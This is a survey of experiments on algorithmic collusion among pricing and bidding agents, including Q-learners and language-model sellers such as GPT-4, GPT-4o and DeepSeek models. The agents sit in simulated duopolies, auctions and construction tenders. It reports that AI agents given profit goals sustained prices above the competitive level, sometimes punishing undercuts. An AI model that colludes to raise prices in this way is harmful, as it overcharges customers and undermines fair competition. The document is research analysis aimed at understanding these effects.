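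The coarse bid grid matters because the programs have to arrive at exactly the same bid. If the steps were one cent instead of 5 per cent of the slot's value, the programs would match by chance less often, and outbidding a rival by one step would cost almost nothing. Rawat reports similar results with 6, 11 and 21 permitted bids, but none of these tests comes near a grid of single cents. Some real platforms do use coarse steps. Banchio and Skrzypacz mention a software directory where bids start at $2 per click and rise by $0.25.

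A million auctions is realistic for an advertising market but a lot for a single pair of bidders. Banchio and Skrzypacz estimate that the New York Times website sells more than 25 million advertising slots a day, which is about a million auctions an hour. One advertiser competes in only a fraction of them. At 5,000 auctions a day, it would need 200 days to reach a million, and its rival would have to use the same software and place the same value on a slot the whole time.

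The simulations show that profit-seeking programs can hold prices far from the competitive level without threats, messages or any memory of what the rival did. The average of 0.24 does not estimate what a real exchange loses, because it depends on the programs being identical, which bids are permitted and how much the programs explore.

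## Experiments on why repeated meeting raises prices

Two pricing programs that compete repeatedly may reach high prices because each has learned to punish undercutting, or because both misjudge what undercutting would earn. The prices look the same either way, so experimenters have looked for the cause by forcing programs to cut their prices, hiding rivals' prices from them, pairing them with different rivals, and making them give less weight to future profits.

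### A forced undercut

The 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues became the model for this work. Its two Q-learning sellers have a cost of 1, offer similar but not identical goods and choose among 15 prices from 1.43 to 1.97. Each seller stores both prices from the last round, so its table has 225 rows. The discount factor δ is 0.95.

If the sellers met only once, each would charge about 1.47 and earn 0.223. A single owner would charge 1.925 for both goods and earn 0.337 on each. If both sellers charge 1.925, the best reply for either in a single round is to cut its price to 1.66. It then earns 0.412, only 22 per cent more, because some customers stay with the more expensive seller. In the running example, where the lower bidder takes everything, undercutting at 110 raises profit by 80 per cent.

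Training ended once no preferred price in either table had changed for 100,000 rounds, which took about a million rounds in total, according to Frick. The average profit gain Δ was 0.85. Calvano and colleagues then ran a forced-deviation test, which has since become standard. They made one program undercut its rival for a single round, then let both follow their learned rules. The rival's price fell, and then both prices climbed back to their earlier levels. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned a reward-punishment strategy.

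The pattern itself appeared in nearly all of the 1,024 pairs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained in the same market for *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. When one agent was forced to undercut, the other cut its price too in 1,013 pairs, and 98 per cent of pairs returned to their earlier prices, after about five rounds on average. The undercut lost money in 92 per cent of pairs. It gained 0.035 in the first round and lost 0.208 in later ones.

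But a seller can cut its price after an undercut without meaning to punish its rival. Suppose a seller always picks the price that would earn the most if its rival kept its last price. It charges 1.66 after its rival charges 1.925, but only 1.55 after its rival charges 1.66. This best response would look like mild punishment to someone looking for it.

### How two learners can drift upwards together

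The main rival explanation is spontaneous coupling, a term from Banchio and Mantegazza. Suppose contractors A and B may bid only 106 or 110, their cost is 100, and neither program keeps any record of the other's bids. Each earns 3 if both bid 106 and 5 if both bid 110. A contractor that bids 106 against 110 earns 6, and the other earns nothing. Coupling can then work as follows:

1. While both are still bidding at random, they happen to bid 110 in the same few rounds. Each earns 5, so both raise their entries for 110 at the same time.
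2. Both now prefer 110 and keep meeting there.
3. A tries 106 often enough to find that it earns 6, and switches to it. B now earns nothing at 110 and soon moves to 106 too.
4. Both earn 3, and their entries for 106 fall together. If their entries for 110 are still higher, both go back to 110.

Each program ends up comparing the 5 it earns when both bid high with the 3 it earns when both bid low. Undercutting a high bid would earn it 6 instead of 5, but the programs rarely bid differently for long enough to learn that. The advertising buyers in Banchio and Skrzypacz's study returned to low bids in much the same way.

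If A met a new rival before B reacted, A could earn 6 at 106 for longer, and its mistake would be less likely to last. Coupling therefore depends on the same programs continuing to meet but, unlike punishment, doesn't require either to see the other's price. An experimenter can separate the two explanations by changing partners and hiding prices.

### Keeping one partner or changing partners

In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) used the market of Calvano and colleagues with a finer grid of 33 prices. Four programs traded in pairs for 8,000 rounds, in episodes that lasted 50 rounds on average. In half of the 40 runs, each program kept the same partner throughout, and in the other half, the programs were paired at random after every episode. The experimenters also varied whether a program was shown its rival's last price and whether it could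 send messages. Each program combined a Q-learning table with a small language model, but the table had enough weight that the model could not override the table's highest-valued price.

Arslan and colleagues registered their main hypotheses and analysis method before the first of these runs. They chose the post hoc comparisons after seeing data, and the exploratory runs were not part of the registered plan.

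| Fixed partner compared with changing partners | Difference in Δ (95% interval) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions, average over training | +0.27 (0.20 to 0.35) | Registered |
| Rival's price hidden, average over training | +0.30 (0.24 to 0.35) | Post hoc |
| Rival's price hidden, end of training | +0.52 (0.42 to 0.62) | Post hoc |
| Rival's price visible, end of training | +0.15 (−0.13 to 0.46) | Post hoc |
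| Q-learning table alone, average over training | +0.31 (0.27 to 0.34) | Exploratory |
| Q-learning table alone, only two programs in total | −0.03 (−0.07 to 0.02) | Exploratory |

The registered difference was positive in all 20 pairs of runs. Both groups played the same number of rounds at the same δ, so neither the number of rounds nor the meeting frequency can explain the difference.

The most informative results come from programs that could not see their rival's price and so could not have learned to punish undercutting. Their average Δ still rose from 0.23 with changing partners to 0.53 with a fixed partner. Sellers that price at random reach 0.38 in this market, so about half of the gap arose because programs with changing partners became more competitive. Most of the high prices were also easy to exploit. In a post hoc analysis, a moderate price cut would have raised profit immediately,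 without a response from the rival, from 80 per cent of the starting points tested for fixed partners.

When prices were visible, the advantage of a fixed partner was no longer clear by the end of training. Much of the registered effect with visible prices may reflect how fast prices rose, and the two groups might have ended up close together with more training. In exploratory runs of a million rounds with plain Q-learners, the gap between the groups was still 0.77 with hidden prices but only 0.22 with visible ones.

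### How much of the response is punishment

Arslan and colleagues also measured how much of the apparent punishment was an ordinary best response. They ran each trained pair twice from the same point, with and without a forced undercut, and added up how much lower the rival's price was over the next 25 rounds when the undercut occurred. They then calculated how far a seller would have cut its price if it sought only the best price for the current round. In three of the four visible-price conditions, where the rival could notice the undercut, this calculated cut was a third to a half of the measured response. In the fourth, it was larger than the measured response.

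The registered test of whether a fixed partner strengthened the rest of the response was inconclusive. It had only about an even chance of detecting the smallest effect that Arslan and colleagues considered important. Their correction can also hide some real punishment, because a rival that punishes keeps the undercutter's price low for longer, which lowers the best price for a seller that isn't punishing. The experiment shows that prices can rise without punishment, but not how much these programs punish when they can see each other.

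### Is coupling the cause?

Several exploratory runs with plain Q-learners tested the coupling explanation. The effect of repeated meeting on prices disappeared when there were only two programs, as coupling predicts, because "changing" partners then means meeting the same one again. It also disappeared among programs that calculated what every price would have earned and updated all their entries at once. These programs should not make the mistake behind coupling, although their prices ended up further from the competitive level than Arslan and colleagues had expected.

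The number of partners seemed to matter more than the length of each relationship. Programs with one permanent partner had a Δ 0.23 higher than programs that changed partners after every episode. For programs with about three permanent partners, the difference was only 0.05, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.17. A one-in-four chance of a new partner after each episode, or about one change every 200 rounds, lowered prices as much as a change after every episode did.

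These results could also arise because a program with several partners responds to their average behaviour, which is more competitive than that of one cooperative partner. To distinguish this from coupling, Arslan and colleagues compared the programs' tables, which should become similar if the programs are coupled. Partners' tables did grow more alike, but when prices were hidden, about half of the similarity also appeared between programs that had never met. Only about half of the team's predictions about coupling got the direction of the effect right, so coupling is plausible but unproven.

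### Trained pairs with learning switched off

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso looked for punishment in the finished tables of their 1,024 pairs. They measured collusion with a price index that is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price, and the pairs averaged 0.67.

They first forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level instead of cutting it. The rival lowered its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, just as it did after an undercut. Punishing any departure from the usual price can be part of an equilibrium, but a seller doesn't need to deter a rival from charging more.

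The return to high prices was also weak evidence. When learning is off, each pair of prices leads to only one next pair. There are only 225 pairs, so every sequence must eventually repeat, either at a single pair of prices or in a cycle. In 89 per cent of the trained pairs of sellers, all 225 starting points led to the same final pair of prices or cycle, so those sellers would return to their usual prices after any disturbance. Even pairs of tables filled with random numbers returned in 70 per cent of trials, though they took 14 rounds on average, compared with five for the trained sellers.

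This doesn't rule out punishment, because two sellers that briefly punished an undercut and then forgave it would also return from every starting point. The profit from undercutting is a better test, because an effective threat of punishment should make every kind of undercut unprofitable.

For each program, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the most profitable plan against its partner's fixed rule, including plans with several price cuts. The best plan raised discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average, and only 124 of the 2,048 programs were already following theirs. Insufficient training accounts for part of this gain. In five pairs trained until they met the original stopping rule, the average gain was 10.4 per cent, and a one-round undercut failed in all five.

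The learned responses therefore deter a clumsy undercut but usually not a well-planned one. Prices stay high because the programs have almost stopped experimenting by the time their rules settle, so neither discovers the well-planned undercut.

The programs also undercut a rival that was ready to cooperate. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched them with a scripted grim-trigger seller that began at a high price, 77 per cent triggered its permanent punishment within four rounds. This is weaker evidence about how the programs treat their own partners, because the scripted seller may have led them into situations they had rarely met in training.

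### Matching programs that have never met

When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from different training runs, the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Calvano and colleagues had run the same test with learning switched on, and Δ fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of further rounds.

In a registered test, Arslan and colleagues swapped partners between the fixed pairs after training, and Δ fell by 0.18 on average. It fell by 0.33 for programs that could see their rival's price and by only 0.02 for those that could not. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite a similar finding by Eschenbaum and others that collusion carried over to new opponents when each program remembered only its own last price.

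A program that ignores its rival's price has no responses tailored to a particular rival, so switching rivals hurts it less. This might be why the programs in one set of simulated construction tenders coordinated even with new rivals. It also means that switching rivals after training is a poor test of coupling, because coupling acts during training.

The number of permitted prices also affects the outcome. After 2 million rounds of training, the index averaged 0.64 with 15 prices, 0.33 with 50 and 0.23 with 200. Each extra price adds entries to the table, so the program gets less experience of each entry in the same number of rounds. Contractors can usually bid any amount, so the high prices that arise with few permitted prices are a poor guide to tenders.

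### More rounds and faster learners

Frick's programs choose from a continuous range of prices, which avoids this problem. They use soft actor-critic, a method with two neural networks. The critic estimates how profitable each price is in each situation, and the actor selects prices with high estimates. Learning about one price also changes a program's estimates for nearby prices, and the program experiments more in situations where it is less certain. The programs maximise average profit per round, so the learning rule has no δ.

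After 50,000 rounds, Frick switched learning off and forced each seller in turn to make its best one-round undercut. In 36 per cent of these tests, across 100 runs with two sellers each, the rival's response made the undercut unprofitable. Frick averaged the gain over 100 rounds, without discounting later ones. In those cases, the rival cut its price for about one round, and the two sellers then matched each other's gradual increases. Ordinary best responses can't explain the increases, because two sellers that only looked for the best price in the current round would end up at the competitive level.

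In one run that Frick examines closely, both sellers returned to their earlier prices after small undercuts but settled near the competitive price after large ones. Most of the pairs in the audit returned after every disturbance. This pair's behavior is better evidence of learned punishment than the original forced-deviation test, though it comes from a single run.

The 36 per cent figure probably overstates how often collusion was stable. When sellers repeated the undercut for five rounds, 83 per cent of the successful cases still held, or about 30 per cent of the total. Frick also did not calculate the best possible plan against each rival. However, the profitable undercuts typically gained only hundredths of a per cent, so the sellers had little reason to make them.

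Extra rounds did not steadily strengthen deterrence:

| Rounds of training | Undercuts that did not pay |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 41% |
| 20,000 | 32% |
| 30,000 | 29% |
| 40,000 | 31% |
| 50,000 | 36% |

The first figure is high because prices were still close to the competitive level, where undercutting gains little. Prices later rose, while the share of unprofitable undercuts stayed at around a third. By the end, Δ averaged about 0.30, below the 0.40 that Frick gives for sellers pricing at random. With three sellers, Δ averaged about 0.25 and the share was 30 per cent.

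Prices rose fastest among programs that did not punish their rivals. Frick mentions that proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another neural-network method, reached a Δ above 0.80 in about 5,000 rounds. Its programs charged high prices whatever the rival did. A quick rise in prices with practice therefore does not by itself show that the sellers have learned to respond to each other.

### Practice across many short markets

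In most of these simulations, extra rounds give programs both more practice and a longer relationship with their opponents. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi, 2024) comes closer to separating the two. Its sellers resemble airlines that each have a fixed number of seats on the same route. Sales end at departure, and a new episode then begins with the same opponents.

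A known last round should make collusion break down within an episode, as it does in a fixed series of tenders. But programs that learn over many episodes don't necessarily reason backwards from the last round. Friedrich and colleagues found that two neural-network methods, PPO and deep Q-networks, learned to collude. The programs had learned the competitive best response, yet they kept prices high and punished undercutting within the episode.

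The number of sales rounds before departure did not grow during training, so the extra experience must have come from earlier episodes. This supports the idea that accumulated rounds matter, at least when the opponents stay the same. When the researchers made the programs' learning targets unstable, collusion broke down and the programs settled on the competitive best response.

### Sellers that leave rivals out of their demand estimates

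Many firms set prices with a much simpler method than Q-learning. They estimate how their own sales respond to their own price, choose the price that looks most profitable, and repeat. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) shows how this can raise prices if each firm leaves its rivals' prices out of the estimate.

Suppose two firms have no costs, and each sells

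30 − 3 × own price + rival's price

The competitive price is 6, at which each firm sells 18 units. A single owner of both firms would charge 7.50. A firm loses 3 sales if it alone raises its price by 1, but only 2 if both firms do.

If the two prices have tended to move together, a firm that ignores its rival sees its sales fall by 2 for each increase of 1 in its own price. It concludes that its customers care less about price than they do. From 18 sales at a price of 6, it estimates demand as 30 − 2 × price. The most profitable price on that estimate is 7.50, which is also the monopoly price. If the prices had moved independently, the firm would have correctly estimated the loss as 3 and stayed at 6.

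Baek and colleagues show that prices can start to move together even when the firms' early experiments are independent. If both firms begin with similar average prices on the same side of the competitive price, their estimates push both prices in the same direction. The resulting correlation biases their next estimates, and the process repeats. With two firms, at least a quarter of the possible combinations of starting averages are certain to lead to prices above the competitive level.

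The result can depend heavily on the firms' starting prices. In a limiting case with identical starting averages, tiny early variations and unlimited time, firms that start below the competitive price or above the monopoly price end at the monopoly price, while firms that start between the two stay at their starting prices. Simulations based on the Greater Boston rental market also produced prices above the competitive level fairly quickly.

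### Whether the sellers keep experimenting

A correlation of this kind lasts only if the firms stop varying their prices independently. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, study sellers that use a similar method but add a random amount to each price. If the random amounts stay large, prices converge to the competitive level even when every seller ignores its rivals. If they shrink too fast, the final prices depend on chance. In three simulations with identical settings, prices ended near the competitive level, near the collusive level and in between.

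Permanent experimentation reduces revenue, so a seller might prefer to stop experimenting. Wu and Zeevi find that sellers have a better option, which is to include rivals' prices in their estimates. Sellers that do this earn more than those that don't, and if all of them do it, prices are competitive. This makes it doubtful that firms would deliberately ignore rivals' prices in order to collude, though firms that cannot see those prices have to leave them out.

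Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, find a related result for two sellers using bandit algorithms that ignore the rival. The sellers repeatedly choose between a high and a low price in a prisoner's dilemma. In the long run, collusion never emerges if both keep choosing at random some of the time. It sometimes emerges if the randomness fades, and always does if both follow the same rule with no randomness. The last case includes the upper confidence bound (UCB) method, which also produced high prices in one of the simulated public tenders.

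These results suggest that bids do not simply rise with the number of past competitions. Sellers correct their mistakes over additional rounds as long as each keeps running its own experiments, but once they stop experimenting, they repeat the same prices.

### Making bidders short-sighted

Few of these experiments test meeting frequency, which affects prices through the discount factor δ. Calvano's group has since argued that their sellers' collusion is genuine, partly on the grounds that it depends on δ. This dependence suggests genuine collusion but does not prove it, because a higher δ also encouraged collusive prices among advertising programs that could not make threats.

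*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) varies δ in a simulated power market. Four generators submit offers, and the grid operator accepts the cheapest combination that its power lines can carry. Each generator learns how steeply to raise its offers as it produces more. It sees its own output and profit, as well as the price at every point in the grid, but not the other generators' offers.

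Seredyński and Tsaousoglou trained the generators in 18 versions of the market for 100,000 rounds each, with a δ of 0.99. They varied demand, differences in cost and whether the power lines limited supply. Markups were much larger when the lines limited supply. A limited line can leave buyers on one side dependent on a single generator, which can then charge more without collusion. The markups include this ordinary market power because they were measured against offers at cost rather than a one-round equilibrium.

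One experiment took the three versions most suggestive of collusion and forced one generator to keep making the offer that brought it the most immediate profit. In two of the three, both with low demand, the other generators cut their offers and later raised them again. The deviating generator's profit fell. In the third, the others hardly reacted and the deviating generator kept its gain.

Next, they retrained the generators with a very low δ and very little memory. The punishment disappeared from the two versions that had shown it, but the offers did not consistently fall. This suggests that limits on the power lines supported much of the markup, and that the threat of punishment was not necessary to keep it high.

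The researchers reduced δ and memory together, so either change could have removed the punishment, and the experiment does not isolate the effect of meeting frequency. Because they selected suspicious cases, the two-out-of-three result can't be used to estimate how common punishment would be in other markets. The learning method also used joint market information during training, so these generators were less independent than real competitors would be.

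To isolate the effect of meeting frequency, an experimenter would have to vary δ and hold memory, partners, the number of rounds and the amount of experimentation constant. Even then, δ would affect both the strength of any threat and how a Q-learner updates its table. Running the test with both hidden and visible prices would help, because a threat could not explain an effect that appeared when prices were hidden.

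### Sellers that learn or respond at different speeds

Sellers can differ in how often they change their prices and in how much each experience changes their behavior. How often they change prices affects how soon a rival can respond, so it should be considered together with meeting frequency. Arslan and colleagues cite work by Brown and MacKay in which faster algorithms that react to rivals raise prices even without collusion. Baek and colleagues describe work by Lin and Sarıtaç in which unequal response times can also produce prices above the competitive level among firms that leave rivals out of their demand estimates.

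The speed of learning is a separate choice. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* analyses two firms whose programs gradually shift from a high price to a low one. The programs always end at the competitive price, so learning speed affects only the profit the firms make on the way. A faster program undercuts sooner, but it may also make its rival shift sooner.

In the paper's numerical example, both programs start with a 90 per cent chance of charging the high price. If the rival learns at speed 1, a firm earns most by learning at a speed of about 0.91. Learning slightly more slowly is more profitable because each program has a stronger incentive to cut its price when its rival's price is already low. If that incentive is instead at least as strong when the rival's price is high, a firm always gains from learning faster.

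Slower learning can be profitable in a tender with two permitted bids where tied bidders split the work equally. Suppose the permitted bids are 106 and 110. If its rival bids 110, a contractor gains 1 by moving to the lower bid, since its profit rises from 5 to 6. If the rival bids 106, the same move gains 3, because the contractor wins half the work instead of none. Two owners could therefore choose slow programs and collect high markups for some time. Prices would fall as the programs gained experience, but until then an observer might mistake the delay for collusion.

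## Experiments with language-model bidders

Language-model bidders can reach a stable price in tens or hundreds of rounds instead of a million. In the main pricing and bidding experiments, the model's weights stay fixed, so the bidders learn only through the prompt. A bidder that sees the last 20 rounds can use an earlier one only if it made a note of it. The number of rounds played therefore matters less for these bidders, and their earlier training and the owner's wording matter more.

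### Two prompts in a pricing duopoly

Fish and colleagues ran two copies of GPT-4 (the 0613 version) against each other in the market that Calvano's group had used for Q-learners. The competitive price there is 1.47, and a single owner would charge about 1.92. Each run lasted 300 rounds. The model did not know the demand formula or that its rival was also a program.

Of five models, only GPT-4 found the best price when it was the sole seller. In a later test, also with a single seller, GPT-4 found the best price in all 12 runs when it kept its notes, but in only six of 12 when the researchers erased them after every round.

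Fish and colleagues compared two prompts for the duopoly, with 21 runs each. Both made the user's long-run profit the top priority. One, the profit reminder, repeated that priority and warned against anything that would undermine profitability. The other, the volume hint, encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales.

Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts. With the profit reminder, the two sellers together earned close to the monopoly profit, and some charged more than a monopolist would. With the volume hint, the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.69, and the average profit corresponds to a profit gain Δ of about 0.55.

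The volume hint gave GPT-4 no new information. When the researchers asked 20 copies with the profit reminder whether a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more, all 20 answered yes. The two prompts therefore differed in emphasis, though the volume hint also included a request for bolder experiments, which may explain some of the difference in prices.

When one seller had the volume hint and the other had the profit reminder, the seller with the volume hint charged less and earned more. The seller with the profit reminder also charged less than it did against a copy of itself.

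In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-reminder test with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Prices averaged 1.79, and the average profit corresponds to a Δ of 0.43. The newer model still priced well above the competitive level, but it earned less of the possible profit than GPT-4 had.

### Notes about price wars

The sellers' notes may help explain why prices stay high. Of the 88,419 sentences in GPT-4's plans, only 239 mentioned a price war, but nearly all of those were about avoiding one.

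To test whether such notes affect prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early rounds of finished runs. They replaced the seller's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes and had it choose a price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average. When they inserted sentences about undercutting instead, prices fell by 0.038. Erasing the other notes cannot explain both a rise and a fall. The notes influence the price, but the effect is small compared with the monopoly markup of 0.92.

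Fish and colleagues also measured how sellers responded to each other in ordinary play. When a rival's price was 0.10 lower, a seller with the profit reminder charged about 0.01 less in the next round, and a seller with the volume hint charged about 0.002 less. They consider this consistent with a reward-punishment strategy.

But that is weak evidence of punishment, because a seller in this market that cared only about the current round would cut its price by about 0.04 in response. Notes about price wars may have kept GPT-4 from undercutting even though its rival would have reacted only mildly. A large undercut might have drawn a stronger response than the small price changes in ordinary play.

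### Stressing wins or margins in an auction

Fish and colleagues also tested GPT-4 in a first-price auction between two buyers who value the item equally, the setting in which Q-learners had learned to bid low. Both prompts again made long-run profit the top priority and differed in a single clause. In that clause, the researchers told GPT-4 either that lower bids bring higher profits when the bidder wins (the margin emphasis) or that higher bids are more likely to win (the win emphasis).

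Over 12 runs per prompt, bidders with the margin emphasis earned an average of 11.5 per cent of the item's value per auction, and those with the win emphasis earned 0.6 per cent. If both had bid almost nothing, each would have earned 50 per cent. Δ was therefore about 0.23 with the margin emphasis and 0.01 with the win emphasis.

After every auction, the bidders learned the lowest bid that would have won. The same feedback had eliminated low bids among Q-learners that used it to revise all their estimates, but it did not eliminate them among GPT-4 bidders with the margin emphasis.

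### GPT-4o in construction tenders

Heo and colleagues applied the same contrast to construction in *Large Language Models in Construction Bidding*. Two GPT-4o bidders competed for 150 contracts in a row, and the lower bid won. Both estimated the cost at 1.00, and the actual cost then differed from that estimate by up to 0.5 per cent. Each bidder saw both bids from the last 20 tenders and its own notes.

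Both prompts made the contractor's long-term profit the top priority. The win-emphasis prompt added that lower bids are more likely to win, and the margin-emphasis prompt added that higher bids earn more when they win. Heo and colleagues ran each prompt three times in December 2024.

| Prompt | Mean bid, run 1 | Mean bid, run 2 | Mean bid, run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win emphasis | 1.002 | 1.005 | 1.002 |
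| Margin emphasis | 1.056 | 1.039 | 1.049 |

Bids settled within about 40 to 50 tenders under both prompts. The markup was 0.2 to 0.5 per cent when the prompt emphasised winning and 3.9 to 5.6 per cent when it emphasised margin. Three runs per prompt is a small sample, but the two ranges are far apart. Heo and colleagues did not test the profit instruction without either emphasis, so it is unclear whether the margin emphasis raised bids or the win emphasis lowered them.

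The higher bids are not a one-round equilibrium. If both contractors bid 1.05, each earns 0.025 per tender on average, but either could earn 0.04 by bidding 1.04. The bidders' written plans mentioned raising and lowering bids but never coordination. Heo and colleagues did not force either bidder to undercut, so this experiment cannot show whether the threat of retaliation kept bids high.

The record of past tenders also rounded every figure to two decimal places, so a contractor could lose to a slightly lower bid without being able to tell that its rival had undercut it. For example, bids of 1.048 and 1.052 would both appear as 1.05.

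Heo and colleagues estimate that, at about 100 bids a year, such bidding could emerge within several months to a year. The estimate assumes that the same two contractors meet in nearly every tender. If they met in only one tender out of ten, 40 to 50 meetings would take four to five years, and most of each contractor's record would consist of other rivals' bids.

In their later journal paper, Heo and colleagues report that GPT-4o bidders often adopt reward-punishment behaviour, adjusting their bids in response to what competitors do. They also find that market transparency may help the bidders coordinate. This fits the theory of repeated tenders, in which contractors can deter undercutting only if they can detect it. The paper's abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

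### Emphasis is not the same as a goal

Both groups of construction bidders in the conference experiment had the same goal, so the experiment does not compare bidding for profit with bidding for wins. Telling a contractor that low bids win more often does not instruct it to value winning for its own sake.

The bids suggest that emphasizing wins did not make the bidders care only about winning. Two bidders with only that goal would keep undercutting each other below cost unless something stopped them, and Heo and colleagues mention no minimum bid. Their bidders stopped just above the expected cost of 1.00, as competing profit-seekers would.

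Emphasizing wins may have worked by making it more obvious that undercutting could be profitable. The volume hint in the pricing duopoly had a similar message but left prices well above the competitive level, possibly because undercutting gains less there than in a tender, where the lowest bidder takes everything.

A direct test would keep the tender the same and change only the bidders' top priority, from long-term profit to the number of contracts won. It would also need a minimum bid to limit losses. Bidders that act on the new goal should lower their bids to that minimum.

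### Sellers with different patience or information

In most of these experiments, both sellers use the same model with the same instructions. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, changed one seller at a time. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an openly available model, in the same pricing market. Each prompt stated the discount factor δ as a number. They ran each pairing ten times, and each run ended when the two prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds or when 1,000 rounds had passed.

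| Sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price of 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient (δ = 0.95) | 1.80 | 22% |
| Both short-sighted (δ = 0) | 1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| Both patient, one cannot see its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Patient model against a Q-learner that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |
| Patient model against a Q-learner that is still learning | 1.58 | 8% |
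| Both patient, one with a smaller 14B version of the model | 1.78 | 21% |

Comparing patient and short-sighted pairs comes close to testing meeting frequency, because it varies δ while holding the rival and the information fixed. But a δ of zero is extreme, since even rivals that met only once every five years would put some weight on the next meeting.

The models may also have treated δ as a hint about how to behave instead of using it in a calculation. Fish and colleagues added a milder instruction to their volume hint, saying that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price fell only from 1.69 to 1.68, and the plans mentioned price wars more often.

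Keppo and colleagues repeated their test with GPT-5-mini, a closed model from 2025. Two short-sighted sellers charged only 1.05, barely above their cost of 1. A seller that cared only about the current round would earn more by charging a higher price, and two such sellers should end up at 1.47. Two patient sellers charged an average of 2.31, well above the monopoly price, and lost so many customers that Δ would be only about 0.14 if both charged that average.

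This complicates the finding that differences between sellers weaken collusion. Pairing a patient GPT-5-mini seller with a short-sighted one lowered the average price from 2.31 to 2.00. But 2.00 is close to the monopoly price, and two sellers charging it would have a Δ of about 0.96. The lower price helped customers and may also have helped the sellers.

The effect of hiding prices from one seller is easier to connect to the theory, because a seller that struggles to detect an undercut poses a weaker threat of retaliation. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the seller without price data stayed at 1.60, while the other tried higher prices, got no response and settled at 1.55. Hiding prices from both sellers would show whether the high prices depended on retaliation.

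The Q-learner results may be due to an unfamiliar opponent rather than a difference between the two kinds of algorithm. Each Q-learner had trained against another Q-learner before it was paired with the language model. In earlier tests, prices collapsed when Q-learners were paired with a new opponent, even another Q-learner. A fair comparison would also pair the trained Q-learner with an unfamiliar Q-learner.

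### More sellers

Keppo and colleagues also increased the number of patient sellers. Two sellers took 195 rounds on average to settle, three took 208 and four took 542. Five sellers did not settle within 1,000 rounds.

They compared all prices with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as more sellers join the market. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) calculates a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05 for four sellers. The table applies the same demand formula to each group size.

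| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Share of the distance from competitive to monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 0.26 |

Measured this way, prices are 23 per cent above the competitive level with four sellers, rather than 11 per cent, and 15 per cent above it with five sellers, rather than 3 per cent. Extra sellers still make high prices harder to sustain, but five are not enough to make this market competitive.

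Three sellers did better than two and reached the monopoly price exactly. This may be partly luck, because the monopoly price for three sellers is 2.00, a round number that separate sellers can easily settle on.

### Markets of different models

Lee tested whether high prices depend on the sellers using the same model. In September 2026, he put four sellers in the same kind of market, each run by one of four inexpensive models that did little or no reasoning before answering. All four models received a shortened version of the profit reminder and saw the last 20 rounds. Each combination in the table had 20 runs of 200 rounds.

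| Models in the market | Average price | Δ | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| Four Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| Four GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 |
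| Two Gemini, two GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | 1.55 | −0.11 | 2 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

With the same goal and the same prompt, Δ ranged from −0.15 to 0.79 depending on the model, so a profit goal does not reliably lead to collusive profits. GPT-5 nano's Δ was low because its prices usually drifted so far above the monopoly level that the sellers lost most of their customers, not because the sellers competed.

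Opening prices explain much of the difference. Every Gemini seller began at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, both above the monopoly price of 2.05. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which these two models almost stopped changing them. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices settled at 3.00, where each seller earned less than half the competitive profit.

This is the reverse of the usual pattern among Q-learners, whose prices tend to rise as exploration fades. The Gemini and Claude sellers started with high prices and stopped cutting them before they reached the competitive level. More rounds would probably have changed little, since the most profitable runs in rounds 51 to 100 were mostly still the most profitable at the end.

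Retaliation seems to have played a limited part. When a rival newly undercut them after round 30, Gemini sellers lowered their prices in the next round only 22 per cent of the time, and Claude sellers only 18 per cent. DeepSeek sellers took advantage of this. In markets they shared with Gemini, they charged 1.79 against Gemini's 1.85, and they earned more from the high market price that Gemini maintained, with a Δ of 0.87 against 0.59.

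Mixing models did not consistently lower profits. The average Δ was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Profits tended to be higher than expected when Gemini was paired with Claude or DeepSeek, and lower when Claude was paired with DeepSeek or GPT. None of these effects is statistically reliable after Lee corrects for multiple comparisons. There is somewhat stronger evidence that a market with one of each model is less collusive than the average single-model market.

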